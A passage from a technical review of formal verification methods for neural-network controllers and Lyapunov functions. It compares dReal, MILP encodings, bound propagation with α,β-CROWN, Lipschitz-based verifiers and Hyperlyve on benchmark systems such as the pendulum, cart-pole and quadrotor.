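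The number of cells matters too, since a full check of the aircraft requires at least 512 separate MILPs. These are independent and can run in parallel. On a single machine, Wu and colleagues save time by rechecking only the cells that failed in the previous check, then checking the full set again once those pass.

### One training loop, two verifiers

The verifier runs inside a training loop that starts from either a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for a linearised plant, or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The loop trains V and the policy together on states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. A fast gradient search finds most of these states by moving random states in the direction that increases the violation. After a batch of training steps, the exact verifier checks the result. Any counterexamples it finds stay in the training data permanently.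 If it finds none, the loop ends with a proof.

In their ablation, Wu and colleagues replaced every MILP component of this loop with dReal. They tested an inverted pendulum, a car following a circular path, the cart-pole and the aircraft. Path tracking appears twice, once for each kind of starting policy. Each entry summarises ten runs with different random seeds, and the certified region is measured by its area or volume in state space.

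| System (starting policy) | Verifier | Time | Successful runs | Certified region, mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (LQR) | dReal | 6.0 ± 1.7 s | 100% | 57 | 75 |
| Pendulum (LQR) | MILP | 8.1 ± 4.7 s | 100% | 61 | 123 |
| Path tracking (reinforcement learning) | dReal | 600 s (limit) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Path tracking (reinforcement learning) | MILP | 14 ± 11 s | 100% | 9 | 16 |
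| Path tracking (LQR) | dReal | 421 ± 182 s | 60% | 4 | 11 |
| Path tracking (LQR) | MILP | 9.8 ± 4 s | 100% | 8 | 12.5 |
| Cart-pole (LQR) | dReal | over 2 h (limit) | 0% | none | none |
| Cart-pole (LQR) | MILP | 0.9 ± 0.3 h | 100% | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| PVTOL (LQR) | dReal | over 24 h (limit) | 0% | none | none |
| PVTOL (LQR) | MILP | 13 ± 6 h | 100% | 0.011 | 0.028 |

On the pendulum, dReal and MILP took about the same time. dReal was slightly faster on average, but the difference was smaller than the spread in MILP run times.

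Path tracking also has only two state variables, the car's distance from the path and its heading error, yet the gap between MILP and dReal is very large there. In the first version, all ten runs with MILP ended in a proof, while none with dReal did within 600 seconds. The starting policy had two hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons each and came from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was minus a tenth of the state's distance from the origin. PPO took about 155 seconds, so the 14 seconds in the table must exclude it. The Lyapunov training loop then adjusted the policy further, so the proof applies to the resulting network rather than the one PPO produced.

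From the linear starting policy, dReal succeeded in six runs out of ten. Assuming the four failures were counted as 600 seconds each, the successful runs averaged about 300 seconds, roughly thirty times the MILP time. Starting from the PPO network instead added only four seconds to the MILP time, but dReal never succeeded. Case splits over the policy's 16 neurons could explain this, but the evidence is weak because changing the starting policy also leads training to a different V.

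### How far the times can be trusted

Each time in the table covers a whole training process. A slow verifier allows fewer rounds of training, and its counterexamples may lead to different networks, so the table cannot be used to compare how long the solvers take on the same query.

MILP is also slow without the gradient search. When Wu and colleagues removed that search from their loop, the MILP solver had to find every counterexample. The pendulum took more than 300 seconds, and 80% of runs succeeded. Path tracking took more than 550 seconds, and 10% of runs succeeded. That is worse than dReal's result from the linear start with the gradient search on.

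Because of the time limits, the measurements give only a lower bound on how much slower dReal was on the harder systems. It was at least 43 times slower on path tracking with the PPO policy. On the cart-pole and the aircraft, it was at least about twice as slow, but the true factor could be much larger.

The baseline methods give some information about single dReal queries. An LQR baseline has a linear policy and a quadratic V, so its formula contains no neural network. For the pendulum and path tracking, this baseline finished in under a second. For the cart-pole, dReal found a violation in the region between 0.1 and 0.16 from the origin. When the outer limit was 0.15 instead, it gave no answer within two hours. For the aircraft, it needed ten hours to find a violation in a region reaching out to 0.5, and the remaining 14 hours were not enough to decide the region reaching 0.4. No ReLU encoding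 can be to blame for these failures. Sines, products and quotients in four or six variables were enough. (Wu and colleagues do not report MILP times for these queries, so they do not show that MILP would have done better.)

The set-up favoured MILP in other ways. The networks use ReLU and time is discrete, which suits a linear solver. In the continuous-time, tanh setting of Chang and colleagues, a MILP would have to approximate the network as well as the plant. The MILP verifier also had bounds tailored to each plant and used CPLEX, a mature commercial solver. An equally careful reformulation for dReal, with tighter contraction or a better splitting order, might have narrowed the gap. I doubt it would have closed the gap on the aircraft, but nobody seems to have tried it.

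The networks are small, and so are the certified regions for the harder systems. The cart-pole's mean region has a volume of 0.021, the same as a four-dimensional cube that extends 0.19 from the origin in each coordinate, although V was checked as far out as 1. The equivalent cube for the aircraft extends 0.24.

### The encoding nobody has isolated

The ablation replaces the whole verifier, so it cannot show whether the constraint z(z − 1) = 0 is slower or faster than a native binary variable. No published experiment appears to run the same verification queries with both encodings.

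The closest related work is *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), which formulates the same ReLU network once with binary variables and once with complementarity constraints of the form y(y − x) = 0, giving a system of non-linear inequalities without integers. The second formulation suits design problems, where a good solution is useful even without a proof that it is the best. Verification needs a proof that no solution exists, so a numerical optimiser's success on design problems would not carry over. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* warns that the alternatives to big-M tend to produce very hard instances, even for state-of-the-art solvers. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), big-M with binary variables remains the most widely used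 formulation.

There is reason to expect a native binary variable to outperform the equation z(z − 1) = 0 in a solver that uses convex relaxations. The smallest convex set that contains both solutions of the equation is the interval from 0 to 1, which is also the range of a relaxed binary variable. The equation therefore gives the solver no tighter starting relaxation, and it adds a product to handle. At best, the equation can match the native variable, for instance if the solver recognises it and converts z back to a binary variable.

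### The 2017 contest between general solvers

An older experiment ranked the tools differently. Katz and colleagues gave eight queries about their aircraft collision-avoidance networks to four SMT solvers, Gurobi and their own solver, Reluplex. CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5) and Z3 solved none. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds. MathSAT solved the same two but took 2,040 and 9,780 seconds. Gurobi solved three, each in about a second, and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds and the other in 93 seconds.

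According to its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could settle a query without splitting cases and timed out whenever it had to split, which explains its odd record. All the formulas were linear apart from the ReLUs, so the comparison measured how well each tool avoids case splits. The results don't apply to formulas with sines or products, and the comparison did not include dReal.

MILP has since outperformed Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on at least some problems. In *SART*'s experiments on image classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per query, Marabou timed out on 344 of 600 queries, while MIPVerify, a MILP tool that computes tight bounds first, timed out on 187. These classifiers are a different kind of network from the collision-avoidance networks in the 2017 experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the 2017 result is a poor guide to what MILP solvers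 can do now.

### Spending fewer binary variables

Much recent work tries to reduce the number of binary variables, and one approach is to use them only for the neurons that matter most. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds neuron by neuron with many small MILPs, each of which encodes a few ReLUs exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. It chooses these few by solving one linear program and using the solution to estimate how much encoding each neuron exactly would improve the bound. For the same accuracy, this method needs about one-sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule.

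Their full verifier first runs a bound-propagation tool with a short time limit and sends only the unresolved cases to these small MILPs. This reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15% and took an average of 46 to 420 seconds per image. On the same kind of problem, an ordinary MILP that encoded every undecided neuron exactly verified 40% of the images for a network of only 500 ReLUs, and took 6,100 seconds on average.

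Network size was a poor predictor of difficulty in these tests. After 2,000 seconds, bound propagation had left half of the images undecided for the 500-neuron network, but none for a network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify. Policies are usually much smaller than either network, but a stability query covers a whole region of states, and a wide input region leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

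*SART* removes binary variables from the last hidden layer without approximation. When a solver minimises the network's output, a neuron with a positive output weight needs only the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, where x is the neuron's input and y is its output, because minimising pushes y down to max(0, x). Only neurons with negative weights need a binary variable. When the solver maximises the output, the roles swap, so computing both bounds takes half as many binary variables for that layer as the standard encoding. The method doesn't work in earlier layers, because a neuron's output there feeds into further neurons, and either raising or lowering it may improve the objective.

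The same reasoning should help with Lyapunov queries, although *SART* tests only image classifiers. Checking the discrete-time condition means maximising V at the next state minus V at the current state. Each neuron in V's last hidden layer appears in both copies of V with opposite signs, so exactly one of the two needs a binary variable. The policy's neurons still need their binary variables.

On its own, the new encoding reduced the time spent on solved queries by 10 to 34% compared with standard MILP. The gains were much larger when it was combined with a staged procedure, which starts with bounds that are quick to compute, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and moves to the whole network only if that fails. This procedure timed out on 98 of the 600 queries, while MIPVerify timed out on 187. With the standard encoding, it timed out on 105, so the staging accounts for nearly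 all of the improvement.

### Better enclosures for the plant

The work on binary variables does not address the non-linear plant. *Polyhedral Enclosures* automates the part that Wu and colleagues did by hand. It breaks the equations of motion into functions of one variable, encloses each between chains of secants and tangents, and combines the results on a grid. Wu and colleagues solve a separate MILP for each cell, whereas this method puts the whole grid into one MILP and uses binary variables to select the piece that contains the current state. For each step, its tool, OvertPoly, computes a box containing every state the closed loop can reach. This can prove that a car reaches its goal or avoids a collision within a fixed time, but it does not prove stability.

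OvertPoly's main competitor among MILP methods is OVERTVerify, which gives tighter boxes but takes longer on the harder problems. For a car model with four state variables and a policy of 500 neurons, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final set was about 60% larger in volume. CORA, which pushes sets of states through the system without integer variables, was the fastest on a cruise-control problem, at 4.8 seconds against OvertPoly's 12.3. But it crashed on the car model, and its sets were too loose to prove the property for a cart with a rotating actuator.

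The number of binary variables was not the main factor in the running time in these experiments. Selecting one of 512 pieces takes 512 binary variables in a simple encoding but only 9 in a compact one that writes the piece's number in binary. The compact encoding cut the time by 32% for the cart with the actuator and by 16% for the car. Tighter neuron bounds reduced the undecided neurons in the cart's policy from 126 to 53 but saved only about a tenth of the time. Using the problem's structure saved far more time in the cruise-control problem, where each equation involves two or three of the six state variables. A solver that left out the irrelevant equations took 12 seconds instead of 186.

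The policy's weights had the largest effect on run time. OvertPoly needed 562 seconds for the cart's original policy, which has three layers of 100 neurons. A retrained policy with the same architecture, which imitated an optimising controller, took about 2 seconds, and a policy twice as wide took 3 seconds. Such large differences between networks of the same shape are another reason to read the ablation of Wu and colleagues with care, because each verifier in it ended up with its own networks.

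The method scales poorly with the number of coupled variables. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, OVERTVerify took more than three hours when it encoded three time steps together. OvertPoly took less than three hours even with twenty steps, but its sets were by then several orders of magnitude looser.

### Checking a policy against one already known to be stable

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, assume that an engineer already has a stable policy that is too slow to run, such as one that solves an optimisation problem at every step. A neural network imitates this policy, and a mixed-integer program finds the largest difference between the two over the region. If the difference is small enough, the network is stable too. Because their stability conditions include quadratic terms, the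 check is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Further MILPs compute inner and outer approximations of the network's stability region.

In the running example, the baseline could be u = −2x. A deviation from the baseline's action has the same effect as the model error d considered earlier, and V = x² still decreases under a deviation of 0.1 at every state whose distance from the origin is between 0.1 and 1. Any network that stays within 0.1 of the baseline therefore drives all those states into the ball. A MILP solver can find the largest difference between the network and the baseline exactly, because the baseline is a straight line and the problem contains no sine.

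In the version published in 2023, Schwan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a DC-DC power converter. Its limitation is that the baseline needs its own stability proof. For a strongly non-linear plant such as the cart-pole, proving the baseline stable is the original problem again, though for a simpler policy than the network.

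## Measured comparisons with bound propagation

Unlike interval arithmetic, a MILP solver tracks how variables depend on one another, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cell. Bound propagation also tracks these dependencies and needs only a few matrix multiplications per cell, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of cells at once. The main tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues.

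### Linear bounds through the network and the plant

The verifier treats the whole condition as one computation graph, in which each elementary operation takes the results of earlier ones as input. Weighted sums, ReLUs, sines and products are all operations in this graph, so the verifier handles each one the same way whether it belongs to the policy, the plant or V.

For each operation, the verifier finds two linear functions that bound it from below and above over the current range of inputs. For a weighted sum, both are exact. For a sine, they are secants or tangents, like those of Wu and colleagues. For a product of two variables, the verifier chooses one of two lower planes and one of two upper planes. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle described earlier, and the lower line can be αx for any α between 0 and 1.

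To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards from the last operation, replacing each operation by its upper line, or by its lower line if its coefficient is negative, until only the state variables remain. The result is a single linear function of the state, whose largest value over a box is at a corner. The lines depend on the range of each operation's inputs, so the verifier first computes those ranges by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the graph. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

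In the running example, V' = 2x·s with s = sin x + u, and x lies between 0.1 and 1. Both neurons are decided, so u is exactly −2x. The tangent at 0.55 gives s ≤ 0.054 − 1.147x, which is at most −0.061 on the box. One of the upper planes for the product is then

x·s ≤ −0.061x + 0.1s + 0.0061.

Replacing s by its upper line gives x·s ≤ 0.0115 − 0.176x. This bound is largest at x = 0.1, where it is about −0.006, so V' is at most −0.012 on the whole box. The true maximum is −0.020. One box is enough to settle the query, whereas interval arithmetic needed nine evaluations even after a person had divided out the factor 2x.

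The other upper plane for the product is also valid, but it is useless here because it only shows that x·s is below 0.98 at x = 0.1. Any weighted average of the two planes is valid too, as is any slope α for an undecided ReLU. α,β-CROWN tunes these choices by gradient steps to make the bound as tight as it can. The α in its name refers to this tuning, and the β refers to extra parameters that account for splits on individual neurons.

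Undecided neurons still make the bounds less accurate. If x ranges from −1 to 1, both neurons are undecided, and the tightest linear bounds with α = 1/2 are −1 − 2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 2x. The slope is right, but each bound is off by 1. Splitting the box at 0 makes both bounds exact.

As with linear programming, one pass is enough for three or twelve separate copies of the running example because their bounds add up. Real plants are harder because their variables interact.

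### Splitting thousands of boxes at once

If the bound on a box is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box in two and bounds each half. It can halve either the longest side or the side that affects the bound most, which is the one with the largest product of width and coefficient in the final linear function. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

α,β-CROWN tries cheaper steps first. A gradient search looks for a violation, then a single pass tries to prove the property without any splitting, and only then does splitting begin, usually with a time limit. The possible answers are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". A "falsified" answer comes with a state at which the search evaluated the actual condition, which makes it stronger evidence than δ-sat.

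For a continuous-time system, V' contains the gradient of V. The tool extends the graph with the steps that compute this gradient and bounds them like any others.

The input region must be a box, so the restriction to a sublevel set is written into the condition with an "or". To show that V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and c₂, the tool checks that every state in the box satisfies V' < 0, V > c₂ or V < c₁. It can discard a smaller box once one of the three holds throughout it. A second check confirms that the closed-loop vector field points inwards on the parts of the box's boundary where V ≤ c₂. The sublevel set may then reach the boundary, so the certified region can be larger than if the whole set had to fit inside the box. In discrete time, the condition also requires the next state to lie in the box, which replaces the band that Wu and colleagues searched for low values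 of V.

Li and colleagues also provide an interface that accepts dReal's commands, so a user can switch tools by changing one line of an existing script. Their tutorial does not compare the two tools' running times.

### A verifier that uses slopes and curvature

In 2023, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami could run dReal only on a simplified version of their problem. They have since written their own verifier and timed it against both tools. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), they train V and the policy as networks with a prescribed Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. They use this limit to derive bounds on the second and third derivatives of V.

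The verifier evaluates the condition at the middle of a box and subtracts a bound on how far it could drop elsewhere in the box. In the running example, the condition is that 2x − sin x stays positive. The crudest version bounds the drop by three times the box's half-width, because the slope never exceeds 3. It needs nine evaluations and ends with the same five boxes as interval arithmetic. A better version bounds the drop by the slope at the midpoint times the half-width, plus half the squared half-width, because the second derivative never exceeds 1. It fails on the full box, where the lower bound is −0.04, but succeeds on both halves, so three evaluations are enough.

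The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. The error shrinks in proportion to the box's width without slopes, and to the square of the width with them. Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits on the number of boxes for both versions. Both limits are exponential in the number of variables, but slopes halve the exponent. For four variables, a region of volume 1, a precision of 0.001 and constants of 1, the limits are about 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes without slopes and 1.6 × 10⁷ with them.

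### Six systems at equal precision

Wei and colleagues tested six systems, each with a bounded disturbance such as wind or friction. V was a tanh network with 128 neurons in each hidden layer. They set the precision to 10⁻⁶ for every tool and trained each case with four random seeds. The table gives average times for the decrease check when V has two layers (one hidden layer and an output layer).

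| System (state variables) | dReal | α,β-CROWN | New verifier, ordinary processor | New verifier, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | about 989 s; two of four runs over 1 h | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Path following (2) | 3.8 s | no valid number | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system (3) | about 107 s; three of four runs over 1 h | no valid number | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | over 4 h | no valid number | 89 s | 13 s |
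| Planar quadrotor (6) | over 6 h | no valid number | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm (8) | over 12 h | internal error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

Checking that V is positive should be much easier, since it doesn't involve the plant. For the pendulum, dReal took 0.06 seconds when V had two layers, 55 seconds with three, and more than an hour with four. The new verifier took about 0.3 seconds on a graphics processor in each case. The pendulum's state has only two variables, so dimension cannot explain dReal's slowdown. The likely cause is that interval arithmetic treats the 128 outputs of one layer as independent when it sums them in the next, which makes the bounds looser with every layer. With four or more state variables, dReal took more than an hour on this check even when V had two layers.

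α,β-CROWN proved positivity for every system, in between 0.9 and 14 seconds. On the decrease check it succeeded only for the pendulum. In the other systems, the computation of the bounds produced "not a number", the value that a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero, or stopped with an error. The cart-pole still failed when the researchers built V from two other kinds of Lipschitz network. They do not diagnose the cause, and it may lie in how they wrote the condition, which includes the length of a gradient vector. Other work has used α,β-CROWN to verify policies for a planar quadrotor, and Li and colleagues report that training directly on the verifier's bounds made one such model five times faster to verify. The failures are therefore a warning about the tool's robustness, not evidence that linear bounds cannot handle these plants.

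The networks in this comparison suited the new verifier better than dReal. The verifier's curvature bounds come from the networks' Lipschitz construction, and the equivalent bounds for ordinary networks grow much faster with depth. The Lipschitz constraint also restricts what a network can represent, although multiplying V by a constant partly compensates. Layers of 128 neurons are large for dReal, and earlier studies with it mostly kept V to two layers, in part because the solver could not handle more.

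"Equal precision" also means different things for different tools. dReal's unsat applies to the exact formula. The new verifier reports success if its lower bound is non-negative, which is a proof in the same sense. But it also reports success if its upper and lower bounds on the worst case are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even when the lower bound is slightly negative. For the cart-pole, the required rate of decrease at the edge of the excluded ball is only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a success of the second kind would not quite prove that V falls there. The published times do not show which kind of success was reached.

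### Hyperlyve: one linear piece at a time

A ReLU network is linear on each of many polyhedral regions, and Hyperlyve checks these regions separately. The gradient of V is constant inside a region, so the only nonlinearity left in V' comes from the closed-loop dynamics. In the running example with V = |x|, the regions are x > 0 and x < 0, and V' = sin x − 2x on the first. Checking that V is positive is even easier, because a linear function on a polyhedron is smallest at a corner, so it is enough to evaluate V at the corners of every region.

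In May 2026, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues introduced Hyperlyve, a method for networks with one hidden layer, and compared it with α,β-CROWN under a two-hour limit. On a ten-variable system with 1,024 regions, Hyperlyve took 115 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 740. On two coupled oscillators with four variables and 80 neurons, Hyperlyve verified a valid V with 876,655 regions in about 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN reached the limit without an answer. On an invalid V for the same system, the two took about the same time. None of these systems had a neural policy.

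The first version did not prove the decrease condition. It searched for the largest V' in each region by sampling and local optimisation, which is certain to find the maximum only as the samples become infinitely dense. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) fixed this in the November paper, also titled *Hyperlyve*, by computing guaranteed linear bounds on V' with the same kind of bound propagation as α,β-CROWN. The new version tightens these bounds with small linear programs that describe the region's exact shape, and splits where necessary. It also handles deep networks. The excluded neighbourhood of the origin extends only 10⁻⁶ in each coordinate, compared with 0.1 or so in many of the studies above.

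It was compared with LyZNet and Fossil, which both use dReal, and with a two-stage method built on α,β-CROWN. Fossil trains networks with squared activations and uses dReal to check the resulting polynomials. For the two-stage method, the table gives the total time of both stages. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| System (state variables) | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
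| Polynomial system, box to ±10 (2) | 12 s | 225 s | 410 s | 8 s |
| Same system, x₁ to ±100 (2) | over 1 h | 175 s | over 1 h | 19 s |
| Pendulum with tanh policy (2) | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system (3) | over 1 h | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-joint arm with tanh policy (4) | over 1 h | over 1 h | error | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model (3) | 2.6 s | 150 s | not run | 7 s |
| Epidemic model (4) | 3.1 s | over 1 h | not run | 6 s |
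| Epidemic model (10) | over 1 h | not run | not run | 77 s |

Fossil and dReal were fastest on the two smallest epidemic models, whose equations are polynomials. Hyperlyve was fastest on the others and was the only tool to finish on the arm, in 53 minutes, less than seven minutes before the time limit. The arm's V had 3,010 regions, fewer than a third of the number for the Lorenz system, so most of that time was probably spent on the arm's equations and policy.

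These comparisons are looser than those of Wei and colleagues because every tool trained its own V, with its own architecture and size. Hyperlyve's networks had at most 24 neurons per layer, and the two-stage method's had up to 64. The tools also certify different things. LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve checks the Lyapunov conditions on the whole box. Yarbrough and colleagues count the box as a larger certified volume, but as the earlier example with x' = −x + 3y showed, V can fall throughout a box that is not a region of attraction. The polynomial system in the first row has x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, so at the state (9, 9), x₁ grows at a rate of 72 and the trajectory leaves the box almost immediately. This system is stable from every starting state, but a check confined to the box does not prove it.

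Hyperlyve also requires V to be a ReLU network and the closed loop to be smooth, which excludes most ReLU policies. The policy must already exist, because Hyperlyve trains only V. The number of regions can grow exponentially, although the tool has listed 6.4 million of them for an eight-variable network in about 16 minutes.

The 2026 stability benchmark described earlier, from the annual verification competition, replaces the quadrotor's equations with a ReLU network. Its results therefore don't show how the tools handle sines and products, though the competition would be a natural place for a neutral comparison.

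### What holds dReal back

According to Wei and colleagues, dReal is slow because it uses only the range of each function, not its slope, and because it runs only on CPUs. Its published algorithm also takes one box at a time from a stack. The measurements by Wei and colleagues make it possible to roughly separate these effects.

The graphics processor made the new verifier about seven times faster on the cart-pole's decrease check and about fourteen times faster on the quadrotor's, but it was often slower than the ordinary processor on the smallest problems. Slopes had a much larger effect on the cart-pole. Without them, the decrease check on the graphics processor exceeded four hours instead of taking 13 seconds, at least a thousand times longer, and the positivity check exceeded four hours instead of taking a third of a second. With slopes, the decrease check took 89 seconds on an ordinary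 processor, where dReal had failed to finish in four hours. The version without slopes is only a stand-in for dReal, because it uses a single Lipschitz constant instead of interval arithmetic. On the pendulum, leaving out the slopes made the verifier faster because there were few boxes to save.

Hyperlyve points the same way, since it ran on a 64-core processor without a graphics card.

The theory behind dReal allows both linear bounds and processing boxes in parallel. A contraction step that also used linear bounds could still meet the three conditions for the δ-guarantee. Handling many boxes at once would not affect the guarantee either, because each box is a separate subproblem. Both changes are engineering work that someone would have to take on, since dReal's development has stalled.

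Bound propagation has already borrowed from solvers like dReal. Clip-and-Verify, an extension of α,β-CROWN, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a box before splitting it, which is much the same idea as contraction.

The worst-case number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whatever the hardware. Even with slopes and a graphics processor, the decrease check took 13 seconds for four variables, about eight minutes for six, and nine and a half hours for eight. With the same constants as before, the worst-case limit for the twelve variables of a full quadrotor is about 3 × 10²⁴ boxes, though actual counts are usually far lower.

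## Systems verified so far

Most published proofs with dReal cover systems of two to four state variables, and many of them verify a simple policy. In the best-known work, by Chang and colleagues, the Lyapunov function is a neural network, but the policy is almost always linear.

### A learner and a falsifier

Chang and colleagues train a candidate Lyapunov function V and the policy together on a single loss. For each sampled state x, the loss adds max(0, −V(x)), which penalises negative values of V, and max(0, V'(x)), which penalises increases in V along trajectories. It also includes V(0)², which pushes V towards zero at the equilibrium. The loss is zero when the Lyapunov conditions hold at every sample. dReal then searches the whole region for a violation. Any state it returns is added to the training set, and training resumes. If dReal returns unsat, the conditions are proved for the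 whole region and training ends.

V starts from random weights, but the policy starts from the LQR controller because gradient descent rarely finds a good policy from a random start. An optional loss term ties the growth of V to the distance from the origin so that the sublevel sets of V fill more of the region.

In the running example, suppose the training loop keeps V fixed at x² and adjusts only the weight w in u = −wx, starting from a badly trained 0.95 with samples between 0.6 and 1. V' is negative at every sample, so the loss is zero, but dReal finds a violation, say at x = 0.3. With that state in the training set, gradient descent raises w to 0.985, where V' at 0.3 reaches zero. States closer to the origin still violate the condition, so dReal returns another violation, and w rises towards 0.9983. Beyond that value, V' is negative everywhere from 0.1 to 1.

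The loop can stall at this point. At w = 0.9984, V' at x = 0.1 is about minus one millionth. With δ = 0.001, dReal may still return that state as a counterexample. Chang and colleagues point out that spurious counterexamples do not harm the correctness of the final result, which is true. But the loss at such a state is zero, so training on it changes nothing. (With w = 0.9984 the state would also settle at about 0.098, inside the excluded ball, and never reach zero.)

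Later versions of the loop avoid the stall by requiring V' to be negative by a margin. Hu and colleagues penalise every state where V' is above −ε‖x‖². In the example, ε = 0.2 raises w to about 1.1. V' is then at most −0.002, which is negative by more than δ, and the closed loop is also stable at zero.

Chang and colleagues tested four systems. The times below are presumably in seconds. Their ε limits the squared distance from the origin, so the excluded radius is the square root of ε.

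| System (state variables) | Training time | dReal time | Training iterations | Excluded radius | Conditions hold up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 | 0.2 | radius 6 |
| Path following (2) | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 | 0.1 | radius 0.8 |
| Ducted fan, hovering (6) | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 | 0.1 | radius not given |
| Two-link robot (4) | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 | 0.1 | radius 0.5 |

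dReal accounted for at most 7% of the total time. During training the falsifier used ε = 0.25, which excludes a ball of radius 0.5 if the formula is taken literally. For the two-link robot that ball is the entire region, so the proof rests on the later recheck with ε = 0.01.

dReal took 51 seconds on the ducted fan, but in later measurements it needed more than six hours for a six-variable quadrotor. The fan was easier partly because its policy was not a large network and δ was 0.01 instead of 0.000001. Chang and colleagues also relaxed the Lyapunov conditions slightly for the fan and the two-link robot once training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so an unsat answer for these systems proves only the relaxed conditions.

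Relaxing the condition on V' slightly can let a faulty policy pass. In the running example with the weight of 0.95, V' is at most about 0.008 between 0.1 and 1. If the condition allowed values up to 0.01, this policy would pass even though it leaves the state stuck at 0.55. The pendulum and path-following proofs do not have this weakness.

The main advantage claimed for the loop was the size of the certified region. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than with LQR. For the pendulum, the LQR region is an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and sum-of-squares programming gives one with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. They report that the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's complete check, but also that many trajectories escape its region. These two results conflict, because no trajectory can leave a sublevel set throughout which V falls. The region in their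 plot is therefore probably not a sublevel set that the check covered.

### Plants known only from data

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, applied the loop to plants whose equations are unknown. They trained a network φ on measured data to predict x' from the state and the action. They then trained V and the policy on φ and used dReal to check the result, with φ replacing the plant in the formula.

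The prediction error acts like the model errors considered earlier, so dReal has to prove V' < −β instead of V' < 0, where β exceeds the largest possible effect of the error on V'. Zhou and colleagues bound that effect in four steps:

- Every state and action lies within a distance d of some measured sample.
- At the samples themselves, φ is wrong by at most α.
- Between a sample and a nearby point, the plant's output changes by at most K_f·d and the network's by at most K_φ·d, where K_f and K_φ are Lipschitz constants.
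- The total error is therefore at most K_f·d + α + K_φ·d, and it changes V' by at most that amount times M, the largest slope of V.

For a unicycle following a path, K_f is 45, K_φ is 108, d is 0.0001, α is 0.007 and M is 4.43. With these values, the error is at most 0.022 and its effect on V' is at most 0.099, just under the β of 0.1 that dReal verified.

The value of d is the hardest part of this calculation to justify. Training draws states and actions independently, and the action ranges from −5 to 5. It would take about five trillion samples to put one within 0.0001 of every combination of two state variables and an action. Zhou and colleagues used nine million samples in their experiment on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has no action. With d = 0.001, β would have to be 0.71, which is a much harder condition to prove. The argument also requires knowing K_f and the plant's linear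 approximation at the equilibrium, and no solver can check either against an unknown plant.

The margin β also enlarges the excluded ball. In the running example, V' is below −0.1 only beyond a distance of about 0.22, so a margin of 0.1 more than doubles the ball's radius.

The policies in these experiments are again small. The unicycle policy, u = 5·tanh(kx + b), is a single saturating neuron initialized from the LQR solution. The Lyapunov function V has six hidden neurons and the learned plant model has 100 to 200, so most of the neurons dReal had to handle were in the plant model. All the test systems have two state variables. The certified regions were comparable to those found with the true equations.

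In 2023, Wei and colleagues trained a policy network for a pendulum using a model whose mass and length were deliberately wrong by 20%. The policy adds a four-layer tanh network to an LQR controller and limits the sum with a saturation filter. V contained a three-layer network with 64 neurons in each layer. To make the problem small enough for dReal, they removed a layer from each of these networks and from the network that corrects the model. With δ = 0.001 and an excluded radius of 0.3, dReal found no counterexample, and the certified region covered about 35% of the state space. The region for the full-size networks, estimated only from sampled states, was 37%, so removing the layers made little difference to the region's size on this system. For a third-order system and a cart-pole, they report estimated regions of 16% and 1.2% but no solver check.

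In August 2026, Hu and colleagues verified larger policies, with one hidden layer of 50 to 80 tanh neurons and a V of the same size. They estimated their plant model, a weighted sum of known terms, from 50 to 300 samples. This model keeps the plant's part of the formula short, so more of the solver's computation can go toward the policy.

They also design the networks so that several properties hold without a proof. They subtract each network's output at the origin from its output everywhere, which makes V(0) and the action at the origin exactly zero, whereas Chang and colleagues only penalise a non-zero V(0). For the levitated ball, a tanh on the policy's output keeps the control voltage within its limits, so the solver doesn't have to check them. They also scale each state variable to lie between −1 and 1. Before calling dReal, they look for violations with faster methods, including a gradient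 search and a particle swarm. They start 30% of the searches near the edge of the excluded ball around the origin, where verification most often fails.

dReal verified all three of their test systems, but the regions are modest. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, each variable ranges from −1 to 1, while the uncontrolled system's chaotic motion extends over tens of units. For the levitated ball, the air gap may deviate from its target by about a fifth.

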